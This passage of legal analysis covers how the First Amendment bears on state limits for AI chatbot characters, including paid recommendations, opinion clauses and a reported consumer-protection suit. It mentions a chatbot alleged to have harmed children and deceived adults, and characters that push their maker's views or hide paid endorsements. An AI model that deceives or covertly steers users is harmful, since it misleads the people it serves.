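Under the California reasoning, a feed isn't speech if it only reflects what the user already likes. That reasoning would be least useful for defending limits on the characters that steer most, since a character that brings up its maker's views on fishing looks much more like speech. New York's clause on personal opinions may therefore be hard to defend, even though it applies to every opinion equally. Limits on paid recommendations have a better chance of being upheld because they regulate commercial speech.

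States can also sue under older laws that don't mention chatbots. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection law. The First Amendment gives companies little protection for misleading commercial claims, so a state could use such laws against a character that hides a paid endorsement. It would be much harder to use them against a character that sincerely tells every child not to fish.
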